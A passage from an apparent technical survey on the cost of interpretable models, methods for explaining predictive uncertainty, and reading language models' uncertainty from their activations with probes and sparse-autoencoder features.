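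Eisenberg and colleagues' own method, TICL³, fits one linear rule to the whole table. For each new case, it then uses the foundation model to find the 400 most similar training cases and fits a linear correction to them. The result is a weighted sum that a person can read, and its accuracy is only 1.1 points below TabICLv2's on average. But the weights change from case to case, and the sum doesn't show why those 400 cases counted as similar. On ten datasets, the shared rule alone, which people could learn and apply to every case, was 76.1% accurate, compared with 89.9% after the correction. So the loss of accuracy also depends on how much of the calculation people need to follow.

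### Images and text

A curve for each input variable is useless when the variables are pixels. One solution is a concept bottleneck model. A neural network first estimates whether the image shows each of a fixed list of concepts that people chose and labelled in the training images. A readable model then calculates the risk from those estimates alone.

The breast-cancer scores from FasterRisk used a lesion's shape and margin, which people had already assessed. In a concept bottleneck model, a network would make these assessments. With invented weights, the second step might be

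log-odds of cancer = −2 + 3 × P(spiky margin) + 1 × P(irregular shape)

If the network gives a spiky margin a probability of 0.9 and an irregular shape 0.2, the log-odds are 0.9 and the risk is 71%. A radiologist who sees that the margin is smooth can change the spiky-margin probability to zero, which lowers the risk to 14%. An ordinary image classifier has no separate margin probability to correct. The first step is still opaque, so the radiologist can see the network's estimate for the margin but not the reason for it.

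This design can lose accuracy because anything missing from the list of concepts cannot affect the risk. Suppose 100 lesions have the same shape and margin, and 30 are cancers. If the cancers have a different texture, an ordinary network might identify them, but the concept model has to give all 100 a risk of 30%. Adding texture to the list would help, although someone would have to label it in thousands of images. A direct connection from the image to the risk could also recover the accuracy, but it would be as hard to interpret as the final correction in FutureRisk.

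A small measured loss in accuracy can also be misleading. If both steps are trained together, the network may learn to encode extra information in the concept values, such as by using 0.91 for a spiky margin with fine texture and 0.93 for one with coarse texture. The model would then be more accurate than its concepts alone allow, and the number would represent more than "spiky margin". Any accuracy comparison should include a check of the concept values against human labels.

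Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with typical parts learned in training, and show which area matched and how closely. Grote and Buchholz discuss one that classifies masses in mammograms. They describe its accuracy as close to the best available but give no figure. They also point out that "interpretable" has a different meaning here. The model is still a deep neural network, and it counts as interpretable because its designers built in the way doctors reason about such images.

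When the input is text, the concepts can be statements, such as "the user asks for an exact dose". A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates gives the risk. The Explainer planned for Scientist AI would work in a similar way. This approach can lose accuracy in the same way, because a threat that none of the statements describes cannot raise the risk estimate.

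Accuracy sometimes clearly matters more than interpretability. Grote and Buchholz give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them in a laboratory, so they have good reason to use the most accurate model even if they can't understand it. An operator who must decide within seconds whether to stop a robot can't test the model's prediction first.

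### Whether people understood the models

Nearly all of these comparisons measure accuracy but infer interpretability from the type of model. Billa and colleagues count the terms in linear models and the nodes in trees, and compare these counts only within each type. They found that simplicity can involve trade-offs even among readable models. An algorithm that searches for the best small tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method and was only slightly less accurate, but it took about a hundred times as long to train.

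A model can be readable and still not make sense. In the credit study, one part of the additive model implied that people with high incomes and small loans were more likely to default than people with low incomes and large loans. The separate curves for income and loan size looked reasonable, but the term that combined them produced this strange pattern. Schwartz and colleagues found that including nine such combined terms improved none of their accuracy measures by more than 0.4%, so leaving them out would reduce accuracy very little.

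TICL³ is one of the few cases in which researchers measured both accuracy and the quality of explanations. In one test, they replaced the most important input variables with average values, one after another, and checked whether the model's confidence fell steadily. The shared linear rule scored better than the full method (0.61 against 0.53, where 1 is perfect), despite being much less accurate. However, this test only measures how the model behaves and doesn't show whether people understand it.

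Studies with people give less support to the usual assumptions, and Grote and Buchholz review several. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that participants could follow a simple model's predictions better but did not make better decisions or manage to correct its mistakes. Kaur and colleagues (2024) found that interpretable models made people overconfident, even when the output was obviously wrong. Bell and colleagues (2022) asked people in two public-policy settings to anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input. They found that opaque models could be as understandable as interpretable ones, and that extra information sometimes seemed to confuse people.

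Grote and Buchholz advise caution about such results because participants are typically students or online workers rather than experts, have little at stake, and are using the model for the first time. A doctor who works with the same score every day may learn to use it well. Still, the studies show that a team should check that its own operators understand the model before accepting a loss of accuracy in return for understanding.

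### Measuring the cost in a particular case

The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to several percentage points, so each team has to measure its own, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did in the heart study. Before looking at any results, they fixed the input variables, the models and the largest loss they would accept, which was 0.005 in AUROC. If they had set this limit afterwards, they could have picked one their preferred model was sure to meet.

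A loss of 0.005 means the model ranks five more pairs wrongly out of every 1,000 pairs of one person who has had a heart attack and one who hasn't. The researchers considered this too small to matter. The loss was also about a tenth of the effect of removing the two variables, and similar in size to the variation between random splits of the data. Another team might need a stricter margin, for instance if each wrong ranking could lead to a death.

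Both models must then score the same test cases, which neither has trained on. The opaque model should be the best one available, with proper tuning. The interpretable model passes if even a pessimistic estimate of its loss is below the margin:

loss + 1.645 × standard error of the loss < 0.005

With the factor of 1.645, a model whose true loss is 0.005 has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing. In the heart study, the loss was 0.8439 − 0.8430 = 0.0009 against CatBoost and 0.0010 against TabICL. The paper's 90% interval for the comparison with TabPFN v2, another foundation model, extends 0.0011 on either side. If the interval for TabICL is about as wide, the pessimistic estimate is 0.0010 + 0.0011 = 0.0021, well within the margin. The additive model passed against all nine alternatives.

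This result depends heavily on the size of the test set, which had 88,413 people, about 5,000 of whom had had a heart attack. With a hundredth as many people, the interval would be about ten times as wide and the pessimistic loss would be about 0.012. The additive model would then fail the test, even with the same measured loss. Many papers would report "no significant difference" in that case, but there would be too little data to rule out an important difference.

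The next step is to repeat the comparison on data from a different time or place, without retraining the models or changing their alarm thresholds. Bin Tareaf and colleagues used the following year's survey, with 430,755 people. Some questions were no longer asked in every state, so they used models with slightly fewer variables. The additive model scored 0.8395, CatBoost 0.8410 and TabICL 0.8411, so the loss was still well below 0.005. However, moving one year ahead in the same survey is a mild change, and data from a hospital abroad would be a harder test.

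A team can also use this second test to see what the loss means in practice. At the chosen thresholds, the additive model flagged 85.9% of the people who had had a heart attack, and CatBoost flagged 85.8%. The additive model correctly cleared 65.6% of everyone else, and CatBoost cleared 66.1%. In this survey, the additive model would therefore raise roughly 2,000 more false alarms than CatBoost, on top of about 138,000, and detect perhaps 20 more real cases. A health service can judge whether that difference is acceptable more easily than it can judge a difference of 0.0015 in AUROC.

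Calibration needs its own comparison because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks people. In the heart study, the additive model and CatBoost ranked people well, but their probabilities were far too high. The models trained with extra weight on the rare cases had calibration errors between 0.23 and 0.29, compared with 0.01 for the foundation models. The weighting made each heart attack count about 17 times as much as a case without one, so a model would estimate a risk of about 50% for a person whose actual risk was the average, 5.7%.

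Without the weighting, the calibration error was 0.003 for the additive model and 0.002 for CatBoost, so the error seen with weighting was not due to interpretability. Adjusting the probabilities using separate validation data also reduced every model's error to 0.005 or less. A fair comparison adjusts both models this way before measuring calibration on the test cases.

The team should also compare the models within important groups, since a small average loss in accuracy could fall mainly on one group. With a single alarm threshold, the additive model detected 75% of past heart attacks in women and 89% in men. XGBoost had almost the same gap, so this problem, too, was not specific to the additive model. Using separate thresholds for women and men nearly closed the gap in both models.

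If the interpretable model fails any of these comparisons, the team can try another readable type or look for better input variables, which mattered more in the heart study than the choice of model. If the loss is still too large, the remaining option is to use the opaque model and explain its estimates by other means.

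## Tracing uncertainty to the inputs that cause it

Most post-hoc explanations of an opaque model show which input variables led to a prediction. An operator who sees a high uncertainty estimate needs to know which variables made the prediction uncertain, and these may not be the same ones.

Suppose a robot estimates the distance to a bowl from the bowl's size in a camera image, and its errors grow in dim light. If the overestimates and underestimates cancel out, the light level doesn't affect the average estimate, but it determines how far off the estimate is likely to be. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with the same structure, in which a standard explanation attributes none of the prediction to the variable that determines its margin of error.

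In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) give another reason to explain uncertainty separately. When a model is uncertain, its prediction may depend more on random aspects of training, such as the starting weights, than on the input. They recommend explaining the prediction when the model is confident and the uncertainty when it isn't.

Sometimes the input that contributes most to a prediction also contributes most to its uncertainty. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) studied a network that corrects gyroscope readings and found that one axis of the gyroscope contributed most to both the correction and its uncertainty.

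A made-up example shows how the methods differ. Two models predict how many metres a braking car will skid, based on the wetness of the road and the wear on the tyres. Zero wetness means a dry road, and zero wear means new tyres.

model A: 3 × wetness + 1 × wear
model B: 1 × wetness + 2 × wear

If wetness and wear are both 1, the models predict 4 and 3 metres. The uncertainty estimate is the variance of the two predictions around their average of 3.5:

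(0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.25

### Gradients and paths

The gradient of an uncertainty estimate shows how fast the estimate would change if each input variable changed slightly. In the skid example, the slope is 1 for wetness and −0.5 for wear, so a slightly drier road or slightly more worn tyres would bring the models' predictions closer together. Gradients are quick to calculate for any neural network. Uncertainty Sensitivity Analysis, an early method from 2017, averages the size of the slopes over many cases to find which variables affect the uncertainty most overall.

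A slope describes only how uncertainty changes close to a given case, and it can be zero where uncertainty is greatest, as it is at the peak of the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. Images pose another problem, because many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large drop in uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues show an ambiguous handwritten digit for which changing the pixels along the slope produces a noisy image rather than a clearer digit, yet the model is confident about the noisy image.

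Path methods add up the slopes along a route from a reference input to the actual one. The best known, integrated gradients, follows a straight line:

contribution of a variable = (actual value − reference value) × average slope along the line

The contributions add up to the difference in uncertainty between the reference and the actual input. With a dry road and new tyres as the reference, wetness contributes 0.5 and wear contributes −0.25, for a total of 0.25. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a network that distinguishes dogs from cats. For one photograph, the method traced the network's uncertainty to a leash and a human hand.

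The result depends on the reference. For images, the reference is often plain black, so black pixels always get a contribution of zero. The model may also be unsure about the black image. If its uncertainty is 0.9 bits for the photograph and 0.8 bits for the black image, the contributions account for only 0.1 bits. The images along the line are also unlike anything in the training data, which makes the contributions noisy.

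Perez and colleagues address these problems with a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images. They use it to find a reference image, which is similar to the actual image but which the classifier puts in the same class with almost no uncertainty. They then use the model to change the reference gradually into the actual image. To test the method, they blurred the parts of each image that it ranked as the main sources of uncertainty. When the task was to recognise smiles, blurring 5% of the image's information removed up to 32% of the uncertainty, compared with 8% for ordinary integrated gradients. For handwritten digits, following a straight line from the realistic reference to the actual image worked equally well (87% for both), so a better reference was enough on its own.

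Path methods compute a new gradient at every step. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this as requiring too much computation to be practical for language models with a trillion parameters.

### Shapley values applied to entropy

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Watson and colleagues use them to divide entropy among input variables. Each variable's share is the change in entropy when its value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the values could become known.

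Suppose a robot predicts whether it can grasp a bowl, and its predictions have an average entropy of 0.5 bits across all scenes. The average is 0.8 bits in dim light and 0.7 bits when the bowl is transparent. In the current scene, the light is dim and the bowl is transparent, and the prediction has an entropy of 0.9 bits.

dim light: ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.7)] = 0.25
transparent bowl: ½ × [(0.7 − 0.5) + (0.9 − 0.8)] = 0.15

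The shares add up to 0.4 bits, the amount by which this scene is more uncertain than average. The same calculation works for the aleatoric or epistemic part of the entropy alone, but any problems in separating the two parts also affect the result.

This method works with any type of model and needs no labelled test data. In one experiment, Watson and colleagues added a little noise to a single variable in each of four test datasets, and could clearly identify that variable from the Shapley values. This could help an operator find which sensor has started to drift. In another experiment, they ranked variables by their effect on the uncertainty. With half the data missing, the ranking had an AUROC of 0.68, so it is only a rough guide to which missing value to measure next.

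The main obstacle is the number of combinations. With 40 variables, an exact calculation for one of them involves more than 500 billion combinations of the others, so programs use a sample. They also have to fill in the values treated as unknown, which can create cases that never occur if the variables are related. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) extends the approach to predictions with several related outputs, such as a bowl's horizontal and vertical position. It separates a variable's effect on each output's uncertainty from its effect on how the outputs depend on each other.

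### CLUE

A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the model's prediction to become certain. In the skid example, the smallest such change is to lower wetness from 1 to 0.5, where both models predict 2.5 metres.

For images, the search must avoid the meaningless noise that gradients produce. CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, therefore searches inside a generative model, which compresses each input into a short list of numbers, z, and can turn such a list back into a realistic input. Starting from the compressed version of the original, CLUE adjusts z in up to 35 steps to minimise

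uncertainty about the rebuilt input + λ × its distance from the original

A larger λ keeps the new input closer to the original but may leave more uncertainty. The explanation is the difference between the two inputs, which for a badly written digit might be a redrawn lower half.

The researchers tested CLUE on four tables of data and a set of handwritten digits. They used artificial data from a known source so they could check whether each change removed real uncertainty or only exploited a weakness in the model. One score combined the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On the digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty. A single gradient step scored 0.66 and 0.68, and U-FIDO, which replaces selected variables with typical values, scored 0.38 and 0.50. Across all five datasets, CLUE won outright in only four of ten comparisons.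 U-FIDO also won four, including both on the smallest table, which has just four variables.

CLUE did better in a test with people. Participants saw one case where the model's prediction was uncertain and another where it was certain, and had to say whether its prediction for a third would be certain. In one question about reoffending, the uncertain case was a white man with a previous conviction, and the certain case was a Black man without one. Ten graduate students in machine learning answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the certain case.

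| Source of the certain case | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Chosen by other people | 62.2% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% |
| One gradient step | 52.8% |

The gradient-based cases were less helpful than random ones. CLUE's lead of 20 percentage points is large, but the participants were not experts in law or criminal justice, and the test did not measure whether the explanations led to better decisions.

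CLUE can also give misleading explanations if its generative model is weak. Antorán and colleagues found that compressing and rebuilding an uncertain digit with such a model greatly reduced the classifier's uncertainty before any search began. The explanation then highlights details that the generative model couldn't reproduce, whether or not they caused the classifier's uncertainty. To check for this, a user can rebuild the original input without a search and see how much uncertainty remains.

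There may also be several different changes to an input that would each reduce the model's uncertainty. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) gives the example of an ambiguous digit that can become a clear 7 or a clear 9. The paper extends CLUE in two versions, neither of which can determine which digit the writer meant. One looks for a varied set of changes. The other learns one standard change for each class, which cuts the time per image from 4.7 seconds to 0.02 but gives every uncertain 4 the same explanation.

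### Second-order methods

The methods so far give each variable a single number, which can hide how variables combine. In the skid example, one could measure a variable's importance by setting it to zero and checking how the variance changes. On a dry road the models predict 1 and 2 metres, so the variance is still 0.25 and wetness seems irrelevant. With new tyres the models predict 3 and 1 metres, and the variance rises to 1.0.

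Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, first divide each model's prediction among the input variables. Model A gets 3 metres from wetness and 1 from wear, while model B gets 1 and 2. The method then measures how these contributions vary between the models:

wetness alone: variance of 3 and 1 = 1.0
wear alone: variance of 1 and 2 = 0.25
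interaction: 2 × covariance = 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0
total: 1.0 + 0.25 − 1.0 = 0.25

The models' estimates of the effect of wetness differ greatly. But the model that gives more weight to wetness gives less to wear, so the two differences nearly cancel.

| Method | Wetness | Wear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting one variable to zero | 0 | −0.75 | not measured |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, starting from zero | 0.5 | −0.25 | split equally |
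| Second-order | 1.0 | 0.25 | −1.0 |

The same calculation works for an ensemble of neural networks when combined with any method that divides a prediction among its inputs. It adds little computing time. However, 1,000 variables have about 500,000 interactions, far too many to read, so Bley and colleagues either drop the interactions or split each one equally between its two variables.

They tested both versions on seven datasets by removing the highest-ranked variables one at a time and measuring how quickly the uncertainty fell. Lower scores are better. The second-order versions shown here use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

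| Method | Ten separate networks | One network with units randomly switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order, interactions dropped | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Second-order, interactions split | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| LRP applied directly to the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Gradient | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The best version leaves out interactions, even though they motivated the method. In the skid example, it would give values of 1.0 and 0.25, which add up to five times the actual uncertainty. It also can never show that a variable reduces uncertainty. Bley and colleagues suggest that interactions hold only near the original case and become unreliable as the test removes more variables. The benchmark therefore supports comparing the models' separate explanations, but not reporting the interactions.

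A study of German electricity prices gives better evidence for the interactions. During a storm in February 2020, forecasts were especially uncertain around midnight, and the method traced this to a combination of high renewable output and low demand. The researchers therefore looked at the difference between demand and renewable output, and found that uncertainty over the whole month tended to be higher when it was small.

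*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of these methods that drop the interactions, using eight measures of quality. Gradient-based explanations were more consistent when repeated than those based on altering the inputs, and they responded more reliably when the researchers increased epistemic uncertainty. But agreement between methods was low. Schiller and colleagues also warn against combining the second-order method with explanations that rely on random sampling, because these vary from run to run and would make even identical models seem to disagree.

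*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) measures uncertainty by how badly a network reconstructs a patient's data. Each variable's contribution is its own reconstruction error, so the method needs no separate explanation step. This should work well for unusual values, but it is less suited to patients whose values are all ordinary and fit two diagnoses equally well.

### Conflicting evidence, explained in words

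When a language model checks a claim against several documents, its uncertainty may come from a conflict between two of them. A score for each word would not show this conflict clearly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm not sure" would not either. A user given only these signals cannot tell which disagreement to resolve.

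Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, have the model describe the conflict in words. Their method is also called CLUE but is unrelated to the one above. It has three steps:

1. Calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral.
2. Use the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly it connects different words, to find related passages in the claim and the evidence. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
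3. Give the three most important pairs to the first model and have it explain how they affect its confidence.

An AI system's uncertainty about whether a vitamin prevents flu might come from two trials, one that found fewer infections and a larger one that found no difference. A fact-checker who knows this could compare the two trials.

To test whether the explanations reflected the model's uncertainty, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input. A faithful explanation should mention an inserted word more often when the word changes the entropy a lot. When the researchers simply asked for an explanation, the correlation between mentions and entropy change was negative for all three models on both datasets, from −0.03 to −0.13. The best version of their method, which also reduces the model's attention to other text, raised the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.10, still very weak.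 The explanations mentioned at most 44% of the pairs supplied.

Twelve people ranked three explanations for each claim, one from the simple request and two from versions of the new method. A new explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. Random ranking would have put a new explanation first 67% of the time, since two of the three were new. The study therefore gives some evidence that the new explanations are more helpful, but almost none that they are better overall. The method covers only conflicts in the evidence, so it cannot explain uncertainty caused by missing evidence.

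### Measuring again, gathering data or asking a person

If an explanation identifies a particular input as the source of uncertainty, the operator can first check whether the measurement is right. If a second sensor measures the road's wetness as 0.5, the two skid models agree. But the operator should not change a correct reading to 0.5 because of a counterfactual explanation, since the models would then agree on an estimate for a different wetness from the road's actual wetness.

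If the measurement is right, developers can gather more data, and the second-order result shows which data would help most. On a wet road with new tyres, the models predict 3 metres and 1 metre, so one test skid could show which is more accurate. With a wetness of 1 and a wear of 2, both predict 5 metres, so a test would not help developers choose between them.

Bley and colleagues tried this approach with networks that classified faces as male or female and had been trained only on faces without glasses. The explanations traced much of the uncertainty to the glasses. Training on faces with glasses reduced that uncertainty and raised accuracy from 97.9% to 98.2%. But the researchers examined only the 100 images whose uncertainty had fallen most, so the explanations may be less clear for typical images.

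Collecting more cases of the same kind reduces only epistemic uncertainty, so reducing aleatoric uncertainty may require an additional variable. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that the model may then need more data to learn how to use that variable. They also show that a linear model can be confident in a region where it has no data, while a more flexible model is uncertain there. None of the methods in this section would alert an operator to the problem with the linear model's prediction, because the model reports no uncertainty to explain.

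The remaining option is to hand the case to a person, with the reason for the doubt. *Increasing Confidence in AI Models by Explaining Uncertainty in Predictions* (Abeyrathna and Hafver, 2025) describes such a system for predicting bankruptcy from records of 250 companies. One model learned simple rules, and a probabilistic version of it predicted each case 100 times. A case counted as uncertain if between 20% and 80% of its predictions were "bankrupt". Another rule-based model then learned the rule that the uncertain cases shared, "Competitiveness is Average". An expert would need to review only the 52 uncertain companies, or 20.8% of the total.

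The rule is easy to read, but following it would have led the expert to review the wrong cases. None of the 52 companies went bankrupt, and the first model had classified them all correctly. The uncertainty came from the probabilistic version, which had learned a different rule from the same data. The researchers also simulated the expert by assuming that every company with average competitiveness was safe. They added 500 training examples labelled on that assumption, and accuracy rose from 98.4% to nearly 99.5%. But the simulation changed the labels of companies that had gone bankrupt, so the higher accuracy does not show that the system got better at predicting bankruptcy.

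## Reading a language model's uncertainty from its activations

When a language model's answer doesn't include an estimate of its uncertainty, a linear probe on the model's activations can provide one.

The idea of reading a language model's uncertainty from its activations goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), which estimated P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) uses the simplest form of this estimate, a linear probe.

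### Training the probe

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model answer them.
2. Label each of its answers right or wrong.
3. Record the activations at one token and one layer.
4. Fit the probe's weights on most of the questions.
5. Correct the probabilities using questions kept aside for this purpose.
6. Test the probe on new questions, first from the same subject and then from others.

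Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied these choices one at a time, using seven sets of questions and five models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. The labels mattered a great deal. On science questions, a program that compares wording agreed with a human marker on only 55% of answers, while a language model acting as judge agreed on 94%. Refusals need their own labelling rule. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that one judge model marked refusals as factually correct about 88% of the time, while a second did so far less often. A probe trained on the first judge's labels would learn to classify refusals as correct answers.

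Which token the probe should read depends on what the operator wants to do with the estimate. If the probe reads the last token of the question, the system can look up the answer or pass the question to a person before it writes anything. If the probe reads the end of the answer, it can also use what the model wrote. In Brzezinka's tests, detectors that ran after the answer predicted errors better on average than those that ran before it.

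The best layer for reading uncertainty varies between models. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found it at the very end of the three smallest, and roughly half to three-quarters of the way through the others. In one model, AUROC rose from 0.52 at the first layer to 0.92 at the best one. The number of labelled answers matters less. Srey and colleagues found only modest gains from using more than 128 to 256.

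Step 5 is easy to skip, but the probes need it. On questions from the dataset they had trained on, Srey and colleagues' probes for average activations had an AUROC of 0.83 but a calibration error of 0.23. A common correction fits two numbers, a and b, on the questions kept aside:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score + b)))

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a score of 2 gives 73% instead of 88%. The AUROC doesn't change.

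Cho and colleagues found that an even simpler rule works as well as a probe. They reduced the activations to a few numbers that vary closely with the labels, and then calculated two averages, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The confidence in a new answer depends only on its distance from each average:

confidence = e^(−distance to "right") / (e^(−distance to "right") + e^(−distance to "wrong"))

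An answer at a distance of 1 from the "right" average and 2 from the "wrong" average gets a confidence of 73%. Across nine models, this rule's AUROC was within 0.02 of the probe's. The calculation is easy to follow, but the rule is not an explanation because Cho and colleagues don't know what the few numbers represent.

There are two reasons for caution about their results. First, the researchers wrote the right and wrong answers into the model's input, so they tested whether activations reveal errors in supplied text, not in the model's own replies. Second, TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, was the only dataset on which the probe did much better than asking the model. On three more ordinary datasets, asking one of the models whether an answer was right worked about as well as the probe.

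### Moving to a new subject

Srey and colleagues grouped their datasets into short factual, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on different signals. The first column of results gives the average across all five models, and the other two give results for Qwen-3-8B alone.

| Signal | Same dataset | New dataset, same type of question | New type of question |
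|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Activations at the last token and layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The lookback ratio measures how much of the model's attention goes to the question rather than to the words it has already written. It is among the best signals for familiar types of question but close to useless for new ones. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two describe how much the activations differ between layers, and the third is the entropy of the output. It does worse than the lookback ratio on familiar types of question but hardly drops on new ones, probably because a probe with three inputs can't learn much that is specific to one dataset. Small neural networks, which are larger than linear probes, improved on them when the signal was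 weak but generally did worse after a change of dataset.

Internal variance is not a universal answer, though. When the researchers repeated the test on Gemma-3-12B, the order of the signals changed substantially.

Cho and colleagues found even larger losses. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to assign more confidence to wrong answers than to right ones. The activations did contain the information, since new probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or more. But the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones on HaluEval was nearly perpendicular to the one for TruthfulQA.

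Training on several datasets together raised the average AUROC on a dataset left out of training to between 0.73 and 0.91 for five models with at least a billion parameters. For the three smaller GPT-2 models, it stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. The larger models had also been trained to follow instructions and the GPT-2 models had not, so either size or instruction training could explain the difference.

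Uncertainty is even harder to read in long answers. Srey and colleagues had models write about people, cities, films and other subjects, split the text into single claims, and scored each claim. For Qwen-3-8B, a probe trained on 256 claims from biographies had an AUROC of 0.78 on other claims from the same set. Over eight other sets, the probe averaged 0.62, while the entropy of the model's output, which needs no training, averaged 0.68. Probes trained on the seven question sets were among the best methods for Qwen-3-8B, but for the other two models, methods without training were often as good or better.

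*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that probes trained on mathematics did not consistently keep their better calibration on code and factual questions. An operator should therefore treat a probe's probability as untested on any subject its training did not cover. A few hundred labelled answers from the new subject are enough for a first check of the probe, and often enough to train a new one.

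Srey and colleagues tried a workaround for models whose activations are private. They fed the finished text to a second, open model and read that model's activations instead. This sometimes worked as well as reading the original model's activations, but the result depended on the pair of models and on the signal.

### When a model gets nearly everything right

Step 2 needs wrong answers as well as right ones. If a model gets 98% of 1,000 questions right, the probe has only 20 errors to learn from, and it can do well by assigning every answer a 98% chance of being correct. Suppose the model then answers 40% of a harder set of questions correctly. If the probe still assigns 98% to every answer, its calibration error is 0.58.

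Harder questions are expensive to write and don't stay hard for long. Hager and colleagues note that frontier models went from below 10% to over 60% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, within a year of its release. They propose making a copy of the model worse instead, so that it gets easy questions wrong. The operator trains the probe on the copy's activations and errors, then uses the probe on the original model, which keeps its accuracy because only the copy was changed.

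The researchers tried two ways of weakening the copy. Dropout randomly switches off parts of its attention layers. Unlearning adjusts its weights to increase its error on chosen questions. They applied unlearning to easy science questions but not to common-sense questions, so that the probe's training data would include examples of both ignorance and confidence. Either change has to be small, because a probe trained on a very different network would not work on the original.

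Hager and colleagues have no hard questions to test on, so they decide how much to weaken the copy by choosing the version whose probe gives the most varied probabilities on easy questions. They want variation because a probe that gives almost everything 98% doesn't distinguish uncertain answers from confident ones.

The researchers tested the method on three models that got over 90% of the easy questions right. On graduate-level science questions and other difficult technical questions, the new probes were notably better calibrated than probes trained on the unmodified model, and they lost little on easy questions. However, the test only simulated a lack of hard questions with known answers. The models were small enough that the researchers could find such questions and check the result. A developer who had none would have to assume that artificial ignorance resembles real ignorance.

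### Features for known and unknown names

A probe can accurately predict whether a model's answer is right by detecting something that only correlates with correctness, such as the topic or difficulty of the question. Li and colleagues warn that predictors trained on fixed labels tend to learn such patterns. This matters to an operator because a question of a generally hard type calls for a different response than a question about a person the model has no information about.

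Steering can test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found. Cho and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction while it answered questions that it normally got wrong 56% of the time. Pushing one way raised the error rate to 61%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 52%. Pushing along random directions changed it by less than a percentage point. The model seems to use the probe's direction, but that direction cannot be the main thing that determines whether an answer is right.

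Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for something more specific. They asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. A sparse autoencoder then split the activations at the end of each name into internal features, and each feature received a score:

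score for "unknown" = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active for 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The researchers kept the feature with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name, and found a "known" feature in the same way. In the smaller model, the known feature is active for "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, while the unknown feature is active for "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

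When the researchers steered the chat version of the smaller model by raising the unknown feature, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. It also declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Raising the known feature reduced them only slightly, but made the model invent a date of birth for a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The researchers used randomly chosen features as a control. The steering changes were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so the results show what the feature can do but not how much it normally affects the model's answers. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

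The features seem to work partly through attention. When a model recalls a fact, some of its attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, retrieve the fact from the end of the name. These heads attend more to known names. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced that attention, even for known names.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when a model does answer. The best one in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.73 on questions about films, cities and songs. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and on reports of a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The feature is less accurate than many of the probes above, although they were tested on different questions. However, an operator can check what it responds to.

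### Declining by default

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default, and the model answers.

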